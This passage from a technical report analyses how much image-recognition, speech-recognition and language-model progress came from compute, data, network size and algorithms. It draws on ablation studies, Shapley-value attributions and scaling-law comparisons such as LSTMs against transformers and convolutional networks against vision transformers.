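ConvNeXt scored higher than Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size that reached 81.3% accuracy. ConvNeXt uses about 4.5 billion operations per image, only about a tenth more than ResNet-50, so a larger network does not explain its gain over ResNet-50.

The training recipe contributed 2.7 of the 5.9 points, or 46%, and the design the other 54%. In Bello and colleagues' study, training accounted for 73%. The shares differ partly because the two studies made different design changes, but the quality of the recipe also matters. With Wightman and colleagues' medium recipe, which also lasts 300 epochs, ResNet-50 reaches 79.8%. If that recipe were the baseline, the design would add only 2.2 points, and the recipe's share would rise to 63%. ConvNeXt might also do better with a recipe tuned for it, which would raise the design's share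 again.

Liu and colleagues point out that other researchers had already studied each of the design changes over the previous decade, but not all of them together. The combination was important because some changes work only alongside others. Changing the type of normalisation makes an ordinary ResNet less accurate, but it slightly improved the modernised one. When Liu and colleagues first separated the layers that reduce the image size, training failed until they added more normalisation layers. Someone who tested either change alone on ResNet-50 could reasonably have rejected it.

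### An old network with 300 million photographs

The ImageNet comparisons above all kept the number of training photographs fixed. Bello and colleagues found that training on a fixed number of photographs eventually limits progress. Among smaller networks, the error fell steadily as the arithmetic per image increased, but this pattern did not hold for larger ones.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues had already noted in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) that networks kept getting larger and processors more powerful after 2012, while the largest training set in common use stayed at about a million images. They trained ResNet-101, another network from 2015, on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images from the web. An algorithm had assigned the labels, and about 20% of them were wrong.

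Training on JFT-300M first and then on ImageNet raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. Sun and colleagues also tested object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using a score out of 100 that rewards both correct labels and accurately placed boxes. The score was 34.3 with a network trained on ImageNet, 36.7 with one trained on JFT-300M, and 37.4 with one trained on both. When they repeated the experiment with random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images, performance grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase in data brought roughly the same gain.

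Two checks support the result. About 11% of ImageNet's test images had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, but leaving those test images out hardly changed the scores. The number of categories also made little difference. With 30 million images, a network trained on only ImageNet's categories scored 31.2 on COCO, compared with 31.9 for one trained on all 18,000, so most of the gain seems to come from the number of images.

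The extra data was useful only with a lot of computing power. The ImageNet version processed about 160 million images during training, counting repeats, and the JFT-300M version processed 1.15 billion, about seven times as many. After a third of that training, the JFT-300M version scored 35.0 on a second set of COCO images, barely above the ImageNet version's 34.5. By the end it scored 36.8 and was still improving. Sun and colleagues had planned ten passes over the collection but stopped after four, which had already taken two months on 50 graphics processors. They had also tuned most of their settings for a million images, so they believe their results underestimate the value of data.

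The larger network gained more from the extra data. The COCO score rose by 1.9 points for ResNet-50 and by about 3 for the deeper ResNet-152. An earlier study by other researchers had found that detection with AlexNet and a similar network stopped improving at 100 million photographs. Sun and colleagues suspect that those networks were too small, although the photographs were also less varied and had noisier labels. If they are right, a much larger dataset would have helped little in 2012 without a network larger than AlexNet and the compute to train it.

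The ConvNeXt study shows the same pattern. Training first on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images, before training on the usual one raised the accuracy of the smallest network by 0.8 points and that of a network seven times larger by 2.3. This training processed about three and a half times as many images as the standard procedure, so the gain again reflects both more data and more compute.

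On ImageNet, a better training recipe improved ResNet-101's accuracy more than a much larger dataset did. Wightman and colleagues' long recipe raised it from 77.4% to 81.5%, a gain of 4.1 points, with the usual 1.28 million photographs. Sun and colleagues gained 1.7 points on the same network with more than 200 times as many images.

This ranking may not apply to other tasks. When Wightman and colleagues adapted their retrained ResNet-50 to five smaller image collections, the long recipe's advantage over the original was at most 0.7 points and was zero on one collection, though some collections left little room for improvement. Sun and colleagues found clear improvements on every task they tried, including a rise from 76.3 to 81.4 on an older object-detection test. Some of the gain from a recipe tuned on ImageNet may be specific to ImageNet, while training on hundreds of millions of varied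 photographs seems to produce more widely useful features. This explanation is tentative because the two groups tested different tasks.

### The effect of hindsight

The ImageNet reruns all start from networks from 2015, so they measure progress after the breakthrough. They also keep the old network's size fixed or nearly fixed, whereas much of the growth in compute went into larger networks. This makes methods look more important. A rerun can show that an old network could be improved, but not that improving it could have replaced building a bigger one.

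Hindsight adds another bias. Karpathy knew which techniques had become standard over the 33 years after 1989, so although he tried a few ideas that failed, including a miniature vision transformer, he did not have to work through three decades of unsuccessful ones. Each trial of the original set-up also took him a minute and a half, whereas in 1989 it would have taken three to twelve days.

The same calculation for 2012 shows how far knowledge alone could have gone. ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion multiply-add pairs for a full-sized image and about 51% of that for the smaller images in Wightman and colleagues' short recipe. The total for 100 epochs is

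4.1 × 10⁹ × 0.51 × 2 × 3 × 100 × 1.28 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is about 3.4 times OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet. At the same rate, AlexNet's two graphics cards would have finished in about 19 days, and the network would have reached 78.1% accuracy, compared with AlexNet's roughly 63%. In practice, the run would have been more awkward, because the cards had so little memory that the recipe would have needed smaller batches of images.

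Someone who already had the design and the recipe could therefore have achieved most of a decade's progress on 2012 hardware. Finding them on that hardware would have been much harder, because one run of the medium recipe would have taken the two cards nearly four months. The 100 runs that Wightman and colleagues used just to measure the effect of luck would have taken about 30 years.

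## Speech recognition experiments that vary network size, data and depth

Two researchers varied network size and training data on a realistic speech recognition task as early as 1999. Between 2010 and 2012, during the breakthrough, several groups trained deep networks on the same recordings as the older systems they hoped to replace. These experiments bear directly on the breakthrough, and some of them separate changes that AlexNet combined.

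### The hybrid recogniser

All these experiments use a hybrid recogniser, in which a neural network scores short stretches of sound and a hidden Markov model assembles them into words. The recogniser first cuts a recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, then reduces each frame to a short list of numbers that describe how loud the different frequencies are.

A hidden Markov model treats a word as a chain of states, each standing for a speech sound or part of one. With every new frame of audio, the model stays in the same state or moves to the next, each with a certain probability. A separate language model gives the probability of each sequence of words. The program then searches for the sentence with the best combined score.

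The search also needs to know how well each frame fits each state. For decades the standard tool was the Gaussian mixture model, which describes the frames that belong to a state as a blend of bell-shaped distributions. The hybrid recogniser uses a neural network instead. The network takes a frame, usually with its neighbours, and gives a probability for every state. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the frame given the state, which follows from Bayes' rule:

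p(frame | state) = p(state | frame) × p(frame) / p(state)

p(frame) is the same for every candidate sentence, so the program can ignore it and divide the network's output by how common the state is in the training frames. If the network gives silence a probability of 60%, and silence makes up 30% of the training frames, silence scores 2. A rare sound with a probability of 10% that makes up 0.5% of the frames scores 20.

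The hidden Markov model can correct some of the network's mistakes. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, show a network's output for the words "one two three". The output was ambiguous between the two English "th" sounds at the start of "three", but only one of them produces a word, so the hidden Markov model can rule out the other.

### Network size and training data in 1999

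Ellis and Morgan (1999), in *Size matters*, trained hybrid networks to transcribe American broadcast news. Each network had a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output, and 54 outputs for the different speech sounds. They combined four network sizes with four amounts of speech. The corners of their grid had these word error rates, with the approximate number of training frames per weight in brackets:

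| | 9.25 hours of speech | 74 hours of speech |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hidden units | 42.8% (24) | 39.2% (195) |
| 4,000 hidden units | 40.3% (3) | 33.7% (24) |

The larger network alone removed 2.5 percentage points of error and the additional speech alone removed 3.6, but together they removed 9.1. Averaging over the two orders gives these Shapley values:

size: (2.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 4.0 points

data: (3.6 + 6.6) / 2 = 5.1 points

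Size therefore accounts for 44% of the improvement and data for 56%. The two factors reinforce each other even when the gains are expressed as percentages, unlike methods and data in Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 digit reader. If each change had cut the error by the same percentage with or without the other, the two together would have reduced it to 36.9%, but it fell to 33.7%.

The numbers in brackets suggest why. They follow from the network dimensions that Robinson and colleagues give, which imply 171 weights per hidden unit and 225,000 frames per hour. Ellis and Morgan found that, for a limited training time, the best ratio was about 25 frames per weight. The smallest and largest combinations in the table are both close to that ratio. Changing only one factor leaves a large network with too few examples or a small one with more than it can use.

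None of the differences in the results came from better methods, because every network had the same simple design. But an eightfold increase in either network size or data requires eight times as much arithmetic for each pass through the training set, so the best of the four networks, which had both increases, needed about 64 times as much per pass as the smallest.

Treating compute and data as the two factors changes the shares. A team with more compute but only 9.25 hours of speech could have trained the larger network and gained 2.5 points. Without extra compute, a team with 74 hours would have had to use an eighth of the recordings or make fewer passes over them. If the extra recordings alone gained nothing, compute's share is (2.5 + 9.1) / 2 = 5.8 points, or 64%, and data's is 3.3 points. This split is rough, because any benefit from the extra recordings alone would lower compute's share,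 while training an even larger network on 9.25 hours might raise it.

Ellis and Morgan saw diminishing returns in their largest systems, but the gains had not stopped. Robinson and colleagues doubled the network to 8,000 hidden units and nearly doubled the training speech to 142 hours. The larger network, combined with a second network of a different type, had an error rate of 25.4%, compared with 27.2% for the best 4,000-unit network. Some of this gain came from more accurate training labels. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists 27.2% as the error rate of the second network alone.

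The larger network took 21 days to train on special-purpose hardware. Robinson and colleagues count about 10¹⁵ weight updates, each adjusting one weight for one frame. At roughly six operations per update, the run used 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about an eightieth of AlexNet's training compute, yet it took almost four times as long. Their second network ran on an array of 28 signal processors, whose memory limited it to 256 feedback units. Computing power therefore constrained this team, and the grid shows that more of it would have reduced the error further, at least at first.

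### Deep networks from 2010 to 2012

Gaussian mixtures remained the standard for speech recognition in the following decade, partly because of the kind of computing power available. Engineers could easily divide the training of a Gaussian system among many ordinary computers, but a neural network's weight updates depend on each other and are hard to spread across machines. A larger cluster therefore helped the older method more. Graphics processors changed this because they perform many of the operations within a single update at once.

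Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, trained a deep hybrid recogniser on 24 hours of spoken queries to Microsoft's mobile search. Queries averaged about two words, so the researchers measured the share recognised without any errors. On the test set, the deep network got 69.6% of queries entirely right, compared with 63.8% for a strong Gaussian system.

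Their recogniser differed from most earlier hybrids in its depth and in its labels. A speech sound varies with its neighbours, so the "t" in "stop" is not quite the "t" in "tree". Speech researchers therefore use triphones, which are sounds defined together with the sound before and the sound after. There are too many triphones to learn each one separately, so researchers group similar parts of them into shared units called tied states. Gaussian systems already used these. Dahl and colleagues made the network predict 761 tied states directly, and measured the effect on a separate development set:

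| System | Queries entirely right |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 65.5% |
| One hidden layer, labels that ignore neighbouring sounds | 59.3% |
| One hidden layer, tied-state labels | 68.1% |
| Five hidden layers, tied-state labels | 70.3% |
| Five hidden layers, more accurate labels and retuned transitions | 71.7% |

The tied-state labels added 8.8 points, more than any other design choice that Dahl and colleagues tested. With the simpler labels, a shallow network was clearly worse than the Gaussian system, but with tied states it was better. Going from one layer to five added another 2.2 points. A single-layer network with 16,000 hidden units had slightly more weights than the five-layer network but was less accurate, at 68.6%.

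The deep network also relied heavily on the Gaussian method it replaced, because a Gaussian system supplied the tied states and assigned each training frame to one of them. When Dahl and colleagues used a better Gaussian system for this, the deep network improved too.

Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same approach to Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, list the intermediate steps. All but the last of these systems trained on the same 309 hours:

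| System | Weights or other parameters | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
| The same, with neighbouring frames as input | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
| The same, with more accurate labels | 45.1 million | 18.6% |
| The same, after removing most of the weights | 15.2 million | 18.5% |
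| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours of speech | 102.4 million | 18.6% |

Replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a shallow network that took one frame at a time as input raised the error by 2.0 points. Adding neighbouring frames to the input then lowered the error by 3.7 points, and making the network deeper lowered it by another 6.1. The shallow and deep networks had the same number of weights and therefore needed about the same arithmetic per frame, so the 6.1-point gain came from method rather than compute. The deep network also used a training technique called pre-training, which may account for up to 1 point of that gain.

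Hinton and colleagues gave most of the credit to neighbouring frames and tied states. Every network in the table already predicted tied states, so the table leaves out the gain from those labels, and the steps it does include seem to favour depth. Dahl and colleagues measured that gain on the search queries and found that the labels mattered much more than depth. The ranking could differ between the two tasks, or depth could matter more with 13 times as much speech.

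The last row shows that the Gaussian system needed almost seven times as much speech to match the deep network, as well as adjustments for individual speakers and several passes over each recording. The new method therefore reduced the data needed by a factor of at least six or seven. Extra data does not explain any of the networks' improvement over the first Gaussian system on Switchboard, because both used the same recordings.

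The other comparisons in the paper by Hinton and colleagues, a joint account from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, show smaller gains than the one-third reduction in errors on Switchboard. Google's deep network for spoken commands and messages trained on 5,870 hours of speech and had an error rate of 12.3%, while a Gaussian system trained on much more speech had 16.0%. On YouTube videos, with 1,400 hours, the error rate fell only from 52.3% to 47.6%. The designers had narrowed that network to save computation, because it had to predict 17,552 states. On 50 hours of broadcast news, the error rate fell from 18.8% to 17.5%, and the Gaussian system there used elaborate features adjusted for each speaker.

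### Pre-training

At first, many researchers attributed the success of deep speech networks to pre-training, a new way of starting the training. Deep networks with random starting weights were hard to train, and large ones tended to memorise their examples. Pre-training was meant to solve both problems. Each layer in turn learned to model the patterns in its input without labels, and its output became the training data for the next layer. Backpropagation then adjusted the whole network to predict the right states.

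Pre-training helped on small tasks. On TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences, it cut the error rate in recognising individual speech sounds from 23.4% to 22.4% in a six-layer network. On the search queries, Dahl and colleagues found no real difference with one hidden layer, but with two layers pre-training raised the share of queries recognised correctly from 68.2% to 69.6%.

On Switchboard, pre-training accounted for less than one point of the almost nine-point reduction in word error rate, and its benefit was even smaller in networks with five or more hidden layers. Hinton and colleagues concluded that pre-training was "not critical". Training from random weights worked much better than researchers had expected, provided that they chose the scale of those weights carefully and had plenty of labelled speech.

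Another experiment compared labelled and unlabelled recordings. Researchers added 24 hours of speech to the original 24 hours of search queries. When they used the new recordings only for pre-training, without labels, the share of correct queries rose from 69.6% to 69.8%. When they added the same amount of labelled speech, it rose to 71.7%. Pre-training was therefore a poor substitute for labelled data, even though learning without labels had been one of its attractions.

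By 2014 the explanation had largely lost support. Maas, Qi and colleagues report in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) that networks with random starting weights performed nearly as well as pre-trained ones. They describe modern hybrids as quite similar to the older ones, but with more computing power, more training speech and better techniques for adjusting the weights.

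This result supports the compute-bottleneck thesis because it rules out the most prominent candidate for a missing algorithm. But it leaves at least one other candidate, choosing the right scale for the starting weights, which is a useful method even though it takes almost no computation.

According to Hinton and colleagues, the early successes of pre-training revived interest in deep networks for speech. Removing pre-training from the finished recogniser reduces accuracy only slightly, but without it fewer people might have tried to build one, and no ablation can measure that effect.

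### Size and depth with 2,100 hours of speech

The Switchboard comparison changed depth at one network size. Maas and colleagues varied both, and also compared two amounts of speech. Their smaller training set was the 300 hours of Switchboard. The larger one added the Fisher collection of telephone conversations, for a total of about 2,100 hours. These are the word error rates on a combined test set:

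| Weights | 300 hours, 5 layers | 2,100 hours, 1 layer | 2,100 hours, 3 layers | 2,100 hours, 5 layers | 2,100 hours, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 21.2% | 25.8% | 21.4% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| 100 million | 20.8% | 24.6% | 20.6% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 200 million | 20.9% | 24.3% | 20.1% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| 400 million | – | – | – | 19.1% | – |

The Gaussian systems had error rates of 29.0% with 300 hours and 26.9% with 2,100.

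Depth had a much larger effect than size. With 2,100 hours of training data and 36 million weights, going from one hidden layer to five lowered the error rate by 5.2 points. Enlarging the five-layer network to 200 million weights lowered it by another 1.3. The Shapley values, which average each change's effect over both possible orders, are 5.1 points for depth and 1.4 for size, so depth accounts for 78% of the improvement. Each change has nearly the same effect whether it is made first or second.

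A network with three layers and 36 million weights also had a lower error (21.4%) than one with a single layer and 200 million weights (24.3%). Doubling the single-layer network from 100 million to 200 million weights reduced its error by only 0.3 points, so it might never have matched the deeper network at any size. However, increasing the depth from five layers to seven did not reduce the error.

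The networks that Maas and colleagues call small were already large by earlier standards. They estimate that modern speech networks are 10 to 100 times the size of those in the original hybrid experiments, and regard that growth as critical to the networks' success. The table begins after most of this growth, so its finding that further growth brought little does not mean that size had always been unimportant.

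### What the additional speech contributed

With only 300 hours of training data, larger networks mostly memorised the recordings. Going from 36 million to 200 million weights cut the training error from 17.5% to 11.6%, but the test error by only 0.3 points. Dropout, which AlexNet also used, lowered the test error by another 0.2 to 0.4 points. With 2,100 hours, the same increase in size lowered the test error by 1.3 points.

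The split between size and data therefore resembles the one from 1999. From a starting point of 36 million weights and 300 hours of training data, the larger network accounts for 0.8 points of the combined 1.9-point gain and the additional data for 1.1. These shares are 42% and 58%, compared with 44% and 56% in 1999. The agreement is striking for networks that differ in size by a factor of at least 50. It is partly a coincidence, though, because the recent gains are small and the two training sets differ in more than length.

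Maas and colleagues trained the 300-hour networks with a maximum momentum of 0.95 and the 2,100-hour ones with 0.99. Momentum carries part of each weight change over into the next. When they tried 0.95 with 2,100 hours, the error of the smaller, 36-million-weight network was 21.5% instead of 20.6%, slightly worse than the 21.2% it reached with 300 hours. Much or all of the smaller network's apparent gain from more speech could therefore come from the higher momentum.

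The benefit of more data also depends on the test recordings. Training the 200-million-weight network on seven times as much speech lowered its error on CallHome, a set of harder telephone calls, from 26.8% to 23.1%. Its error on the Switchboard test calls, which most resemble the original training set, rose slightly, from 15.0% to 15.3%. The extra speech seems to have helped mainly by adding variety, a benefit that tests on familiar material can't measure.

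The choice of measure matters even more. On the 300-hour task, the larger network classified 86% of held-out frames correctly, compared with 66% for the smaller one. It made less than half as many frame errors as the smaller network, but almost as many word errors. Size would therefore appear to account for a large share of the progress if the networks were judged by frames, but hardly any if they were judged by words.

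Maas and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, the design behind AlexNet. With input features adjusted for each speaker, a plain network had an error rate of 21.2% and a convolutional one 22.0%. With simpler features that preserve the pattern of frequencies, the convolutional network did better, at 22.3% compared with 24.1%. Convolution could replace some hand-designed preparation of the sound, but it did not improve on the best plain network. The deep learning breakthroughs in images and speech shared depth, large networks and graphics processors, but not convolution.

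### How much of the improvement needed faster computers

The comparisons between Gaussian systems and deep networks do not treat computing power as a separate factor. A rough estimate is still possible from the size of the networks. The 21-day run described by Robinson and colleagues performed about 10¹⁵ weight updates. At the same speed, and with the usual 100 frames per second of speech, the later networks would have taken this long:

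| Network | Weights | Weight updates | Time on the hardware of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries, 1 hidden layer | 2.4 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 days |
| Search queries, 2 hidden layers | 6.4 million | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 14 days |
| Search queries, 5 hidden layers | 18 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 40 days |
| Switchboard, 7 hidden layers, one pass only | 45 million | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 105 days |

The figures for the search queries cover the 12 passes that Dahl and colleagues made in each main training run, but not pre-training. They also don't account for memory limits, which might have ruled out the larger networks.

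The single-layer network with tied-state labels would have been practical to train in 2000. It beat the Gaussian system by 2.6 points on the development set, 42% of the full 6.2-point improvement. A lack of computing power does not explain this part of the gain well. Tied states dated from the early 1990s, but hybrid networks of that period had used information about neighbouring sounds only less directly, with small gains.

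Robinson and colleagues had already experimented with the number of states and found that their networks worked best with few. Dahl and colleagues found the opposite, and it is unclear why. Their task and input features were different, and they could take their labels from a Gaussian system that had been refined for another decade.

The Switchboard results support the thesis much more strongly. On the hardware of 2000, one pass over the recordings would have taken three and a half months, and training needs several passes. The recordings dated from the 1990s, so a lack of data did not delay this result. Depth accounts for most of the measured reduction in error, but nobody could have trained the deep network, or a shallow one of the same size, in a reasonable time on that hardware.

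Computing power also limited the search for good designs. Dahl and colleagues trained on only 24 hours of speech so that they could run more experiments. Their best system took about four days to train with a graphics processor and would have taken about three months without one. Hinton and colleagues report that the large tasks required too much computation for much exploration, so researchers tested different depths and layer sizes on TIMIT and then carried over what worked. Part of the reduction in error rates attributed to depth is therefore due to the computers that allowed researchers to test it.

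## Experiments on whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Hernandez and Brown's estimate of effective compute and Ho and colleagues' formula for language models both assume that the compute-equivalent gain is the same in small and large training runs. To test this, researchers train models with an old and a new method, using increasing amounts of compute, and check whether the gap between the two methods widens.

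### Why a single multiplier can mislead

A model's error often falls as a power of its training compute, a relationship known as a scaling law. Suppose the old method's error after C operations is a × C^(−α) and the new method's is b × C^(−β). The larger the exponent, the faster the error falls as compute grows. If the new method can match the old one with C / G operations, then

a × C^(−α) = b × (C / G)^(−β)

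and the gain is

G = (a / b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute, and the new method is a scale-dependent innovation. On logarithmic axes, both laws are straight lines, which are parallel in the first case and diverge in the second.

As an invented example, let α be 0.05 and β be 0.10, and let the two methods have the same error at 10¹⁵ FLOP:

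| New method's compute | Compute the old method needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | 0.01 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 100 |
| 10¹⁹ | 10²³ | 10,000 |

The new method is worse than the old one below 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a researcher with a small computer would reject it. Someone who measured the gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP and assumed it was the same at 10¹⁹ would underestimate the gain at the larger scale by a factor of 100.

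"The gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP" has two meanings, depending on which method uses that much compute. If the new method does, the gain is 100. If the old method does, the new one needs 10¹⁶ FLOP to match it, so the gain is 10. The formula above fixes the old method's compute. Fixing the new method's compute, as in the usual definition of effective compute, gives (a / b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1), which also grows when β is larger than α. Christiano's two tests for chess programs differ in the same way.

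Scale dependence also changes how the credit divides. Suppose a team adopts the new method and raises its compute from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which raises its effective compute 10,000-fold, to 10¹⁹. The usual calculation attributes a factor of 100 each to compute and the method, or half the gain each on a logarithmic scale. But the method's factor of 100 depends on the extra compute, because the method gives no gain at the old budget. The extra compute would have given a factor of 100 even with the old method. The Shapley shares are therefore 75% for compute and 25% for the method.

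### Reverting one component at a time

The most detailed test of scale dependence in language models comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version. They compared how much compute each resulting model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

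| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Ordinary gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simpler normalisation formula | Standard formula | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

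None of these gains reaches a factor of two, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, similar to the original 2017 design, by reverting four components at once. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they started from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that predates the transformer, they measured a gain of 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

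They compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than in the original car because the other parts don't suit it. The techniques in Jordan's image experiments interacted in a similar but milder way.

The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9, so the four transformer changes may overlap much less than the main result suggests. The shortfall from 21.7 is large with either method.

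For improvements they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues used other studies to estimate gains by factors of about 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 from better datasets and about 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by 7.9, these give a total of about 76, far below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated for large models.

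### The widening gap between LSTMs and transformers

To see whether scale explains the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They fitted each family's best results with

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−exponent)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because nobody can predict text exactly.

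| Model | A | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The large difference is between the LSTM and the transformers. Changes made to the transformer after 2017 barely affected the exponent, and neither did replacing AdamW with ordinary gradient descent. With these constants, the amount of compute that an LSTM needs to match a modern transformer is roughly:

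| Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The last row is for the compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. They estimate a gain of 3,360 for that year, using unrounded constants.

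This total assumes that the transformer has a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the LSTM has that budget instead, the same two curves give a gain of only about 365. Gundlach and colleagues formally define the gain using the older method's budget, but their published total matches the calculation that uses the transformer's.

They divide the 3,360 into three factors:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factor of 352 comes from the change from the LSTM to the transformer, which accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues used a multiplier of 7.2 for the transformer at every scale and attributed only about 20% of their total to it.

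The 3.7-fold gain comes from a better rule for dividing compute between network size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any additional compute for a larger network. Under their rule, a team with ten times the compute would make its network 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula that gives factors of 2.8 and 3.5, and they calculated the gain from it instead of training models both ways. The gain grows with compute. It is about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at the 2023 budget, and it would be about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. The older rule therefore wasted little compute until training runs became very large.

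These two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes the remaining factor of 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from algorithms was about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years. Whether algorithms or hardware improved faster therefore depends on the size of the training run.

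Ho and colleagues' total is still about 6.5 times the estimate of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, errors in the exponents and many small improvements could explain the gap. Their estimate has also changed considerably between versions of the paper, and the abstract in the ICML 2026 conference listing gives 6,930.

### Exponential progress or none

When algorithmic gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which method is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all have the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured against those, the rate of progress is zero.

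Both results are correct. A laboratory that still used LSTMs would fall further behind one that already used transformers every year, even if the second laboratory gained nothing new. Steady exponential progress in the published estimates could therefore come from a few old inventions and rapidly growing compute, without a steady supply of new ideas. Because Ho and colleagues' formula has no term for this interaction, much of its effect would appear as yearly progress in methods.

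However, an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that algorithms favour large training runs because researchers developed them while compute was growing. With a fixed compute budget, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories do. If so, holding compute constant in the formula would underestimate what research could have achieved without more compute.

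### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Image recognition offers a similar comparison at a much larger scale. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related, while a vision transformer has far fewer. It cuts a picture into patches, often 16 pixels wide, processes them like the words of a sentence and has to learn from examples how they relate.

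Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, trained vision transformers on three sets of photographs and then adapted them to ImageNet. The top-1 accuracies were:

| First training set | 86 million parameters | 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| Larger ImageNet (14 million) | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT-300M (303 million) | 84.2% | 87.1% |

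When trained only on ImageNet, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, and convolutional ResNets beat both. The transformers overtook the ResNets when trained on the larger collections. A separate test on subsets of JFT-300M compared a small transformer with a ResNet-50 that used a similar amount of computation. The transformer did much worse with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more.

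The vision transformer's advantage over the ResNet depends on scale, but mainly on the number of training images. Once the training set was large enough, its compute advantage hardly changed as compute increased. A small vision transformer reached 80.7% accuracy with 5.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a ResNet needed 1.7 times as much for the same accuracy. A much larger transformer reached 87.1% with 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a ResNet needed 2.1 times as much to reach 87.2%. Across five image collections, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers needed about a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets for the same performance.

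Less careful comparisons give a much larger figure. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a transformer that slightly outperformed BiT-L, the best published ResNet trained on the same images, with about a fifteenth of the processor time. They warn that the training schedule, optimiser and other settings may explain part of such differences, and their controlled comparison suggests that these settings explain most of this one.

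They also tested hybrids, which process an image with a convolutional network before passing it to a transformer. The hybrids were slightly better than pure transformers when trained with little compute, but the advantage disappeared in larger models. As one would expect from Sutton's argument, built-in knowledge about images helped only until the network could learn it from the data.

Later evidence weakens the case that transformers scale better. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, point out that many studies had compared transformers with the original ResNet of 2015, and that nobody had trained convolutional networks with as much compute as the best transformers. They took NFNet, a convolutional design from about the same time as the first vision transformers, and trained it on four billion labelled images without changing the design. The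 figures for processor time below are thousands of core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and those for the transformers are estimates:

| Network | Type | Processor time | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

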